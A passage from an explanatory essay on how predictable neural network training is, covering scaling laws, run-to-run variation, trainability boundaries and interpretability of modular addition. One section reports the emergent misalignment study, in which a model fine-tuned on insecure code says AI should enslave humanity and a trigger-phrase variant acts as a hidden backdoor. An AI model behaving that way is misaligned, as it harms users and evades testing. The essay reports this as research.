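Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the curvature. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9 and the oscillation dies out. At 210, the factor is −1.1 and the oscillation grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

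In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction, usually rises during training until it reaches the threshold of 2/η and then stays close to it. They called this the edge of stability. Existing theory could not explain why training still worked there, since one would expect successful training to stay below the threshold.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give the example of a Vision Transformer, a type of image-recognition network, trained at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose, then the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the oscillation shrank. Similar episodes continued for the rest of training, but the loss fell over the long run.

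The oscillation dies down because the curvature varies from place to place. For example, in a valley that gets narrower in one direction along its floor, the loss can be ½S(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and S(y) is the sharpness. If x jumps between 0.1 and −0.1, the gradient steps across the valley cancel out. The steps along it are proportional to x², which is the same on both sides, and always lead to where the valley is wider. The oscillation therefore moves the network to a region of lower sharpness, where the oscillation dies down.

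Cohen and colleagues averaged out the oscillation to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow. When the network oscillates in only one direction, the weights w move along this path at a rate proportional to:

−∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w)

The first term is ordinary descent on the loss L. The second penalizes the sharpness S by an amount that depends on σ², the average squared size of the oscillation. σ² takes the value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η.

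This flow closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical network types. Cohen and colleagues also derived a flow for RMSProp, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and found that its oscillations move training towards regions where it can take larger steps. The loss along the central flow for gradient descent falls steadily even when the actual loss jumps up and down, so it measures progress more clearly. Averaging over time is a form of coarse-graining, and it works here because the fine motion affects the large-scale motion mainly through one average quantity.

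The derivation is informal and covers only training that uses all the data in every step, whereas engineers nearly always use small batches. Researchers have seen similar behaviour with small batches but have no equally good theory of it. They also can't explain why the sharpness of realistic networks rises. Cohen and colleagues obtain their predictions by simulating the flow on the same network and data, so the flow explains a training run but doesn't offer a quicker way to predict its result.

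### Evidence from an inexact model

Theorists have no way to calculate how accurate their results about neural networks are outside the conditions they can solve, so they have to measure how far each result holds. By contrast, physicists can calculate exactly how wrong the textbook pendulum formula is for wide swings.

The results that have held most widely depend on fewer assumptions. The threshold of 2/η only requires the loss to look like a parabola over short distances, and μP depends mainly on how sums of many terms grow, which has little to do with the task. The NTK's exact predictions fail unless the weights stay nearly still. Once experiments have confirmed a result on ordinary networks, those experiments justify using it there, rather than the simplified model that suggested it.

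A solvable model can also show that an effect can occur without a particular cause. Deep linear networks learn in sudden steps, so a sudden drop in an ordinary network's loss is not by itself evidence that its nonlinear neurons have begun to do something new. But the linear model can't show that the two drops have the same cause. To establish that, researchers would have to change the supposed cause, such as the strength of a pattern in the data, and check that the timing of the drop changes as predicted.

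The NTK describes a network that cannot learn features, so the gap of six percentage points on CIFAR-10 is a rough estimate of how much feature learning contributes on that task.

### Will there be a theory of deep learning?

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues, whose 14 authors include Cohen and Jacot, argued that such results are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

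- solvable models, such as deep linear networks;
- limits, such as infinite width, that simplify a network;
- simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability;
- hyperparameters that theorists can separate from the rest of training, as with μP;
- behaviour shared by very different networks.

As an example of shared behaviour, they cite image generators of different designs that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also report that different networks represent data more similarly as the networks get larger, but acknowledge that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how one measures it.

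The theory they expect would describe only averages and other aggregate quantities, such as the loss over many examples. It would not describe individual weights, for much the same reason that the theory of gases does not describe individual molecules. They also expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. These presumably include the networks in the worst-case proofs, which encode logic problems.

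Many theorists also assume that a practical network approximates an ideal, infinitely large one, as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit they couldn't get any other way.

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, which they expect to be solved within the next decade. The field still lacks a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights, a precise definition of a feature, and a way to predict the exponents of scaling laws from first principles in realistic settings. It also lacks an adequate theory of the data, which matters because whether a given network learns anything useful depends on the data it is trained on. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image-recognition networks could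 memorise random labels for photographs, which teaches them nothing about new photographs.

*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, found this case too ambitious. The reviewer objected that the theory had mostly explained what experimenters already knew. The reviewer considered μP the main exception, but thought engineers could also have found its rules by experiment or from toy models. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind was not useful for large language models.

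Simon and colleagues anticipated the complaint that theory is far from explaining language models. They agree that a full explanation will take considerable time, but say that theories of small parts of the system are already useful, and cite methods for setting hyperparameters, designing optimisers and tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. In the interview, Simon said that μP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling up models. This conflicts with what the engineers told the reviewer, and outsiders can't easily check which account is right because leading AI companies publish little about their training methods.

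Within days, the reviewer softened this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, crediting the work on infinitely wide networks with cumulative progress and with predictions that later proved correct in practice. But the reviewer still considered a theory of why networks generalise, and of which features they learn, "far from established". This assessment seems fair. Experimenters discovered the edge of stability before theorists explained it, which fits the reviewer's complaint, but μP came from theory and then worked on a model with billions of weights. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly observes that successes in AI usually come from exploration and seldom from confirming a prediction.

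The reviewer's other main objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They compare their theory to physics and leave the study of a network's internal mechanisms to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. Their theory might still help by defining terms such as "feature" and by showing when common assumptions about a network's internal parts hold.

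In a few artificial tasks, theory has gone further and explained which features a network learns. One is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. Networks trained on this task learn to represent numbers as waves. Daniel Kunin, who led the April paper with Simon, told Imbue that he and Simon had proved why, using a general account of how networks learn features one at a time. Mathematicians already knew that waves suit this task, but Kunin hopes the same approach will work where nobody knows the right features in advance. He plans to try it on artificial sequences that resemble text but have a known structure.

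## Experiments that repeat, perturb or scale up training

Researchers can train a neural network twice from the same starting weights, change a single number in the second run, and compare the results. Seismologists can't do the equivalent, which would be to rerun the history of the San Andreas fault with one rock moved. Neural network researchers can also train hundreds of small networks to forecast how a large one will turn out. Simon and colleagues describe experiments on networks as unusually easy to design and replicate.

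### Runs that differ by one bit

Two runs of the same training program usually differ in their random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and how the images are randomly cropped or flipped. The chips may also round numbers slightly differently. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied these sources one at a time, training a 14-layer image-recognition network 100 times for each. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

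Every source of variation had about the same effect, and rounding differences alone caused as much disagreement between networks as completely new starting weights. Accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points between runs, and any two networks gave different answers to roughly 10.7% of the test photographs.

To find out why, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by ten percentage points. Both ended at about 90%, but over many such pairs the one-bit change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined. The change had no such effect in single-layer networks, whose weights stayed close to those of the unaltered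 run throughout training.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, investigated when in training the outcome becomes settled. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. Then they blended the two sets of final weights:

blended weights = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

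As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from one network to the other. If the error stays flat along the way, both copies have ended in the same low-error region. If it rises, a barrier separates them.

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies at the very start of training, blends of two good networks did no better than random guessing in all but the smallest case. Copies ended in the same region when they were made after 3% of training for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, and after 20% for a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

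In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same examples in the same order, so they differed only by one small disturbance. Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same disturbance had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large disturbances had any effect. Wider, shallower networks and a more gradual increase in the learning rate reduced the early sensitivity but didn't remove it.

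This sensitivity only partly resembles chaos. Kwok and colleagues found that it faded and that neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially, so the prediction-horizon formula doesn't apply to training. Sensitivity can return when engineers train a finished model further on a new task. In some language models, longer initial training made this second stage less stable.

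Summers and Dinneen, however, did not find the beginning of training especially sensitive. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then introduced randomness, the final accuracy varied almost as much as when runs differed from the start. The results are probably compatible, because the experiments measured different things. Two networks in the same low-error region can still classify individual photographs differently, so training may settle the region long before it settles the classifications. Summers and Dinneen also let the randomness continue to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network only once.

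### Stable totals and unstable answers

Differences between training runs matter less if they cancel out. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with identical settings. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. To check whether the higher-scoring networks were actually better, Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

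The networks' mistakes were almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two successes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, would get both right, and 21.83% did. With independent mistakes, the variance of the error rate on n photographs is:

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the share of runs that get photograph i wrong. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar photographs, so almost all the variation in test scores came from the limited number of test photographs.

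Strevens's explanation of stable frequencies in ecosystems relies on the same kind of near-independence, which ecologists have to check for each system. Jordan checked it directly and found that it fails in some kinds of training. The table includes two sizes of the language model BERT, fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimate for unlimited similar data (points) |
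|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After only four passes, or with BERT-Large, a run that scores well has usually produced a better network. Networks also differ more on unfamiliar inputs. Those trained on ImageNet varied by an estimated 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan could not explain the larger variation on sketches, but it means that networks that are interchangeable in engineers' tests may perform differently under other conditions.

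When training is repeated, language models also vary more in their individual answers than in their overall accuracy. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size had consistent accuracy and went through the main phases of learning at about the same steps. Their agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement on four-option questions is 25%, two models would choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose loss had spiked during training. Ten runs per size are too few to show whether such failures become more common in larger models.

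### Different networks on the same path

Researchers can also track a network's predictions during training instead of its weights. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) did this on CIFAR-10 for 2,296 configurations that differed in design, size, training algorithm, settings and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, yielding 151,407 snapshots.

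A snapshot consists of the probabilities the network gives to ten classes for each of 50,000 photographs. The ten probabilities for a photograph must add up to 1, so each photograph needs only nine numbers and a snapshot needs 450,000. Mao and colleagues measured the distances between snapshots and looked for a map with fewer dimensions that would preserve them. Three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances, and 50 captured 98%.

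Mao and colleagues found that a network's design had the most influence on its path during training, followed by the training algorithm, while the random starting weights had very little. A larger network followed almost the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but faster. Even networks that had first memorised random labels soon joined the usual path when trained on the correct labels.

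Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because nearly all the networks start by giving every class about the same probability and most end by fitting nearly all the training photographs. But these endpoints don't determine the route between them, and the networks did not take the shortest one. On test photographs, where the endpoints differed more, three dimensions still captured 63%. Some runs strayed from the shared path, most of them in the later stages of training with Adam.

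*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the shared path to the task, in which only a few dimensions matter much, and supports this with linear models that can be solved exactly. The explanation fits the earlier finding that deep linear networks learn strong patterns in the data before weak ones. It would also explain how a one-bit change can lead to different weights while the predictions develop in nearly the same way.

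### The border between success and failure

A learning rate that is too high makes training diverge, meaning the loss grows without limit. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) mapped the border between settings where training converges and settings where it diverges. The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights, with a separate learning rate for each of its two layers. Each point on the map stood for one pair of learning rates, and its colour showed whether training converged.

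Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on part of the border in about 50 steps, doubling the magnification each time. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six experimental conditions. One condition used a deep linear network, so the fractal does not depend on nonlinear neurons.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found similar borders for a language model with 95,973 weights, trained on Shakespeare. Their estimated fractal dimensions ranged from about 1.54 to 1.98, where a smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. If D is the dimension and someone knows the learning rates to within ε, the share of the mapped region that lies too close to the border to call is roughly proportional to:

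ε^(2 − D)

Specifying the learning rates ten times more precisely would shrink this share by a factor of 10 for a smooth border, by a factor of 2.9 if D is 1.54, and by only about 5% if D is 1.98. The highest dimensions may partly reflect Torkamandi's definition of success, a final loss below a fixed threshold. Nearly identical runs end with slightly different losses, so runs near the threshold could form a speckled pattern of successes and failures even if none diverged.

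*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) showed that even a simple loss function can produce a fractal border if a cosine ripple is added to it. The border became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning that the loss no longer curved upwards everywhere.

The effect also matters in practice only for settings near the border. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to enlarge, and pointed out that parts of the border cannot be fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the second layer learns, and training becomes ordinary linear regression. But the best settings often lie close to instability, as one might expect from the edge of stability, so automatic searches for them tend to end up where results are erratic.

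### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Scaling laws rely on the stable quantities. The most widely used form for language models is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Researchers estimate E and the other four constants from small models.

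In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28. For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58

Multiplying both the weights and the tokens by 70 gives:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The larger model takes about 4,900 times as much computation to train, since training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. At a loss of 2.58, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2.58), or about 8%. At a loss of 1.94, the probability is about 14%.

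In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data reconstructed from Hoffmann and colleagues' charts. With their constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for the larger model, within 2% of the original prediction. But they estimated the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69, so the two versions' predictions would differ more for much larger models.

The best-known early success was OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the prediction was accurate and used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This was a large extrapolation, but it is a single case that the company chose to publish.

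Researchers have since tested scaling laws on more models. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to networks trained on particle physics data, using 136 combinations of model size and computing power. It then predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards, with errors that averaged 0.26% and reached at most 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of language models with up to 7 billion weights, including some trained on new mixtures of data. Its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%. These results are good, but they would be easier to judge against a baseline.

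### Why scaling laws fail

A scaling law describes well-tuned models, and small models are hard to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tried many combinations of settings at each size. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. The share of combinations that came close to the best possible result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million, so larger models are easier to tune.

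Poor tuning probably contributed to an expensive mistake about how much data large models need. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from their scaling law that, as computing power grows, the number of weights should increase much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should increase at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues write that developers had by then trained several large models on too little data. They cite work that traced the disagreement between the Kaplan and Hoffmann results to how researchers counted weights, raised the learning rate at the start of training, and tuned models of different sizes.

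*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that even when a scaling law is correct, uncertainty about its exponent makes predictions less certain in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the small models. Suppose that the loss above its floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, and that the exponent may be off by 0.005 in either direction. With 1,000 times more compute, this part of the loss will be 71% of its former value, give or take about 2.5 percentage points, or 3.5% of the prediction. With a million times more, the uncertainty only doubles, to 7% of the prediction. Errors grow much faster in chaotic systems, where doubling the length of a forecast squares the factor by which an error is multiplied.

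The calculation assumes that the floor is known, but it often isn't. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The laws agreed near the data but had very different floors, which eventually dominated their predictions. Assumptions about the floor can also change which of two designs is predicted to be better at larger sizes. When Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the layers that rescale signals inside a network, one design was better at every size they tested. The other was predicted to overtake it at some larger size if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

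### From loss to abilities

A company that trains a language model cares less about its loss than about whether it can answer questions or write programs. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 such tasks to see how often performance followed a simple law. In the best case, the score on a task, y, depends on a measure of loss, x, as:

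y = a·e^(cx) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a trend, stayed flat or improved abruptly.

A task's pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, where three showed clearly different trends. For example, scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues caution that their figure describes current practice, and that better measurement may make more tasks predictable.

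The 46 tasks came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). That paper predicted the average score over many tasks and left individual tasks to future work, so its results don't conflict with this finding, although its title seems to. An average can be predictable when most of its parts are not, as with Jordan's test photographs. Predicting the average is of limited use to someone who needs to know whether the next model can do a particular task.

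### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

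Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number, and only a completely correct answer counts. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently, its score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement appears as almost no progress followed by a steep rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the sudden jumps in score became gradual improvements.

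This explains some cases but probably not all. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite evidence that certain jumps remain after a change of metric. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues described another cause, variation between runs. They trained small networks on artificial tasks and tested them on longer inputs than those in the training data. Some runs learned a method that worked on the longer inputs and others did not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size. Someone who trained only one network of each size would see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. In such cases, researchers can predict the probability of success but not the outcome of a single run.

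The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities of neural networks are truly emergent because they result from the cooperation of many neurons and nobody can derive them from descriptions of single neurons. This may be so, but it doesn't settle whether the abilities appear suddenly, since gas pressure is also a collective property and it changes smoothly.

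For forecasting, it matters more whether someone can find, before the jump, an underlying quantity that changes smoothly. In the five-digit example, a forecaster who measured p in small models could extrapolate it and calculate when the score would rise. The rise would still matter to users, because a number with one wrong digit is of little use to them, but it would be expected. However, a suitable quantity is often obvious only after the ability has appeared.

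### A regular trend whose rate changed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the best model's horizon was about an hour. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

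At the older rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. By then, public models had reached up to 27 hours, although on new and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough. Growth stayed exponential, as the forecast assumed, but the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly four. Over the next two years, a doubling time of seven months would multiply the horizon by about 11, and one of 3.6 months by about 100.

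A scaling law describes what happens as a model grows while the training method stays fixed. METR's trend combines changes in model size, data, training methods and spending, any of which may speed up or slow down. Nobody can rerun 2025 with less investment to see which change shortened the doubling time. In this respect the trend is more like an economic statistic than an experiment, even though each model is artificial and its developers have all its weights.

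### Fine-tuning with unexpected effects

Good forecasts of a model's loss are of little help in predicting how it will behave in a new situation. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave almost no such answers.

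Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The training examples contained only flawed code and did not mention enslaving anyone. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

Further experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users said they needed it for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the apparent purpose of the answer mattered. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and hardly any when it was absent, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

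Other researchers later produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. People can now anticipate that this kind of training may have broad effects, which they could not do before 2025. But they learned this by seeing the effect, and no theory had predicted it.

### Easy questions asked more than once

Small changes to a question can also expose weaknesses that a single test does not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) consists of 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some AI model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of each question.

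Requiring a model to answer every version of a question correctly can lower its score even if rewording has no effect. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each version correctly, and its mistakes are random, it will get all five versions of a question right 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the time. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will still score 97%. The lower score therefore shows that many mistakes are intermittent, but not that rewording a question makes a model more likely to fail. Testing that would require comparing repeats of the same wording with reworded versions.

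Intermittent mistakes are in some ways worse for users than consistent ones, because a successful trial doesn't guarantee success the next time. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A user could therefore predict fairly well which kinds of question were risky, but not which attempt would fail.

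### What reruns can settle

Most of the forecasting records from nature and society have no equivalent of the controls in the insecure-code experiment. Betley and colleagues could keep the model and the code the same and change only the reason users gave for requesting it. Sociologists cannot repeat a child's first nine years with one event changed, so they have to compare different children, who also differ in ways that surveys don't record.

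Reruns can also separate chance from missing information, which was difficult in the study of Dutch births. If researchers fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and the rounding, a second training run reproduces the first exactly. All the variation between ordinary runs therefore comes from known sources, which researchers can vary one at a time, as Summers and Dinneen did. Repetition also shows how reliable a single result is. Jordan had 60,000 independent runs, whereas the Californian test of earthquake forecasts covered only 31 earthquakes.

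This advantage shrinks as models grow. If weights and data increase in proportion, the compute needed for training rises with the square of the model's size. Lourie and colleagues (2026) calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost. Companies can seldom afford to train their largest models twice, so anyone who studies such a model has a sample of one, much as climate scientists have one Earth. Researchers can still fine-tune copies or vary the model's inputs, but they can't observe how it would have turned out with different starting weights.

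Researchers can also design experiments only for questions they have thought to ask. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, in models they had fine-tuned for a different study.

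## Attempts to reverse-engineer systems whose parts are all visible

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a trained network for the parts and steps that produce its outputs, so they may find mechanisms nobody had thought to test for. They have complete access to the network, but such access doesn't guarantee an explanation, as two researchers showed when they applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understood.

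### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the simulated chip as a brain and starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its three "behaviours". They could record the state of every transistor at every moment.

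| Method | What it found | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some that only one game needed | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Relating activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strong relationships | The transistors shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
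| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences between modules | It missed an obvious one and reported a false one |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its read-write signal | They said little about how the chip processes information |

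The removal experiment is the easiest to misread. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not others. A transistor that mattered only for Donkey Kong might belong to a circuit for adding numbers that only Donkey Kong happened to need while starting up, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be misleading.

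Jonas and Kording knew that a good answer would describe how the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on a module such as the adder, and stores the result. It would also describe how each module is built from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain is not a chip, and list differences such as the far larger number of inputs to each neuron. They also acknowledge that starting up three games is a poor choice of task. Removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. Someone who could write short test programs for the chip would probably have learned much more.

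These objections limit what the study shows about neuroscience, but it remains good evidence that complete data and a complete wiring diagram are not enough to understand a system. Engineers understand the chip at every level, so the analysis failed because of its methods, not because the chip is too complex to understand. Jonas and Kording could recognize this failure only because they already knew how the chip works.

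### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have worked out the whole method that a few small networks use. In the best-known example, from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, adds numbers modulo 113. This is the clock arithmetic that Kunin and Simon also studied. The network places numbers on a circle and adds angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end.

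With a 12-hour clock in place of 113 numbers, the network first assigns the angle wa to each number a, where w = 2πk/12 and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.

It then combines them, using the school formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

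sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 8 and 7 these give 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°, the angle for 3. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score:

cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less. But the margin is narrow, because 2 and 4 both score 0.87, and with 113 numbers the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. Adding a second circle with k = 5 widens the margin, because neighbouring hours are 150° apart on that circle. The right answer then totals 2 and the best wrong answer totals 1. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used three to eight frequencies.

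Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies. The network failed without the frequencies it was thought to use and kept working without the others. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a control that removes randomly chosen frequencies, 20 times per network, to check whether the damage depends on which frequencies are removed. Researchers can also test every input, since there are only 113 × 113, or 12,769, sums.

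But a network can give the scores expected of this "clock" method while computing them differently. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that use what they called the "pizza" method, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies at 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450°, which is again 90°. The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, like 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. The network must rely on other frequencies for such pairs.

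*Grokking Can Be Steered* shows that the clock and pizza methods would be easy to confuse. The clock formula accounts for 81% of the variation in an artificial set of pizza scores, and the pizza formula accounts for the same share of the variation in clock scores. A better test relies on the fact that, in the pizza method, the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. The test measures the share of that score's variation that remains among pairs the same distance apart. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* all had values of at least 0.976, so they were not using the pizza method.

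Different training settings can lead to different methods, and one network can use more than one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network uses. The general method of adding angles carries over to other networks better than such details do. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a network that reads its inputs one after another, and confirms, by changing the weights, that accuracy depends on the frequencies.

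Multiplication looked much messier at first, because an earlier study found that networks trained on it used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Huu Danh Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, explains the method with discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A single wave in the logarithm spreads evenly over all the frequencies of the number itself, so a simple method can look complicated when the numbers are ordered by value instead of by logarithm.

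In all these cases, it helped that mathematicians already knew methods for the task. Nobody has a comparable list of methods for writing a poem or refusing a dangerous request.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

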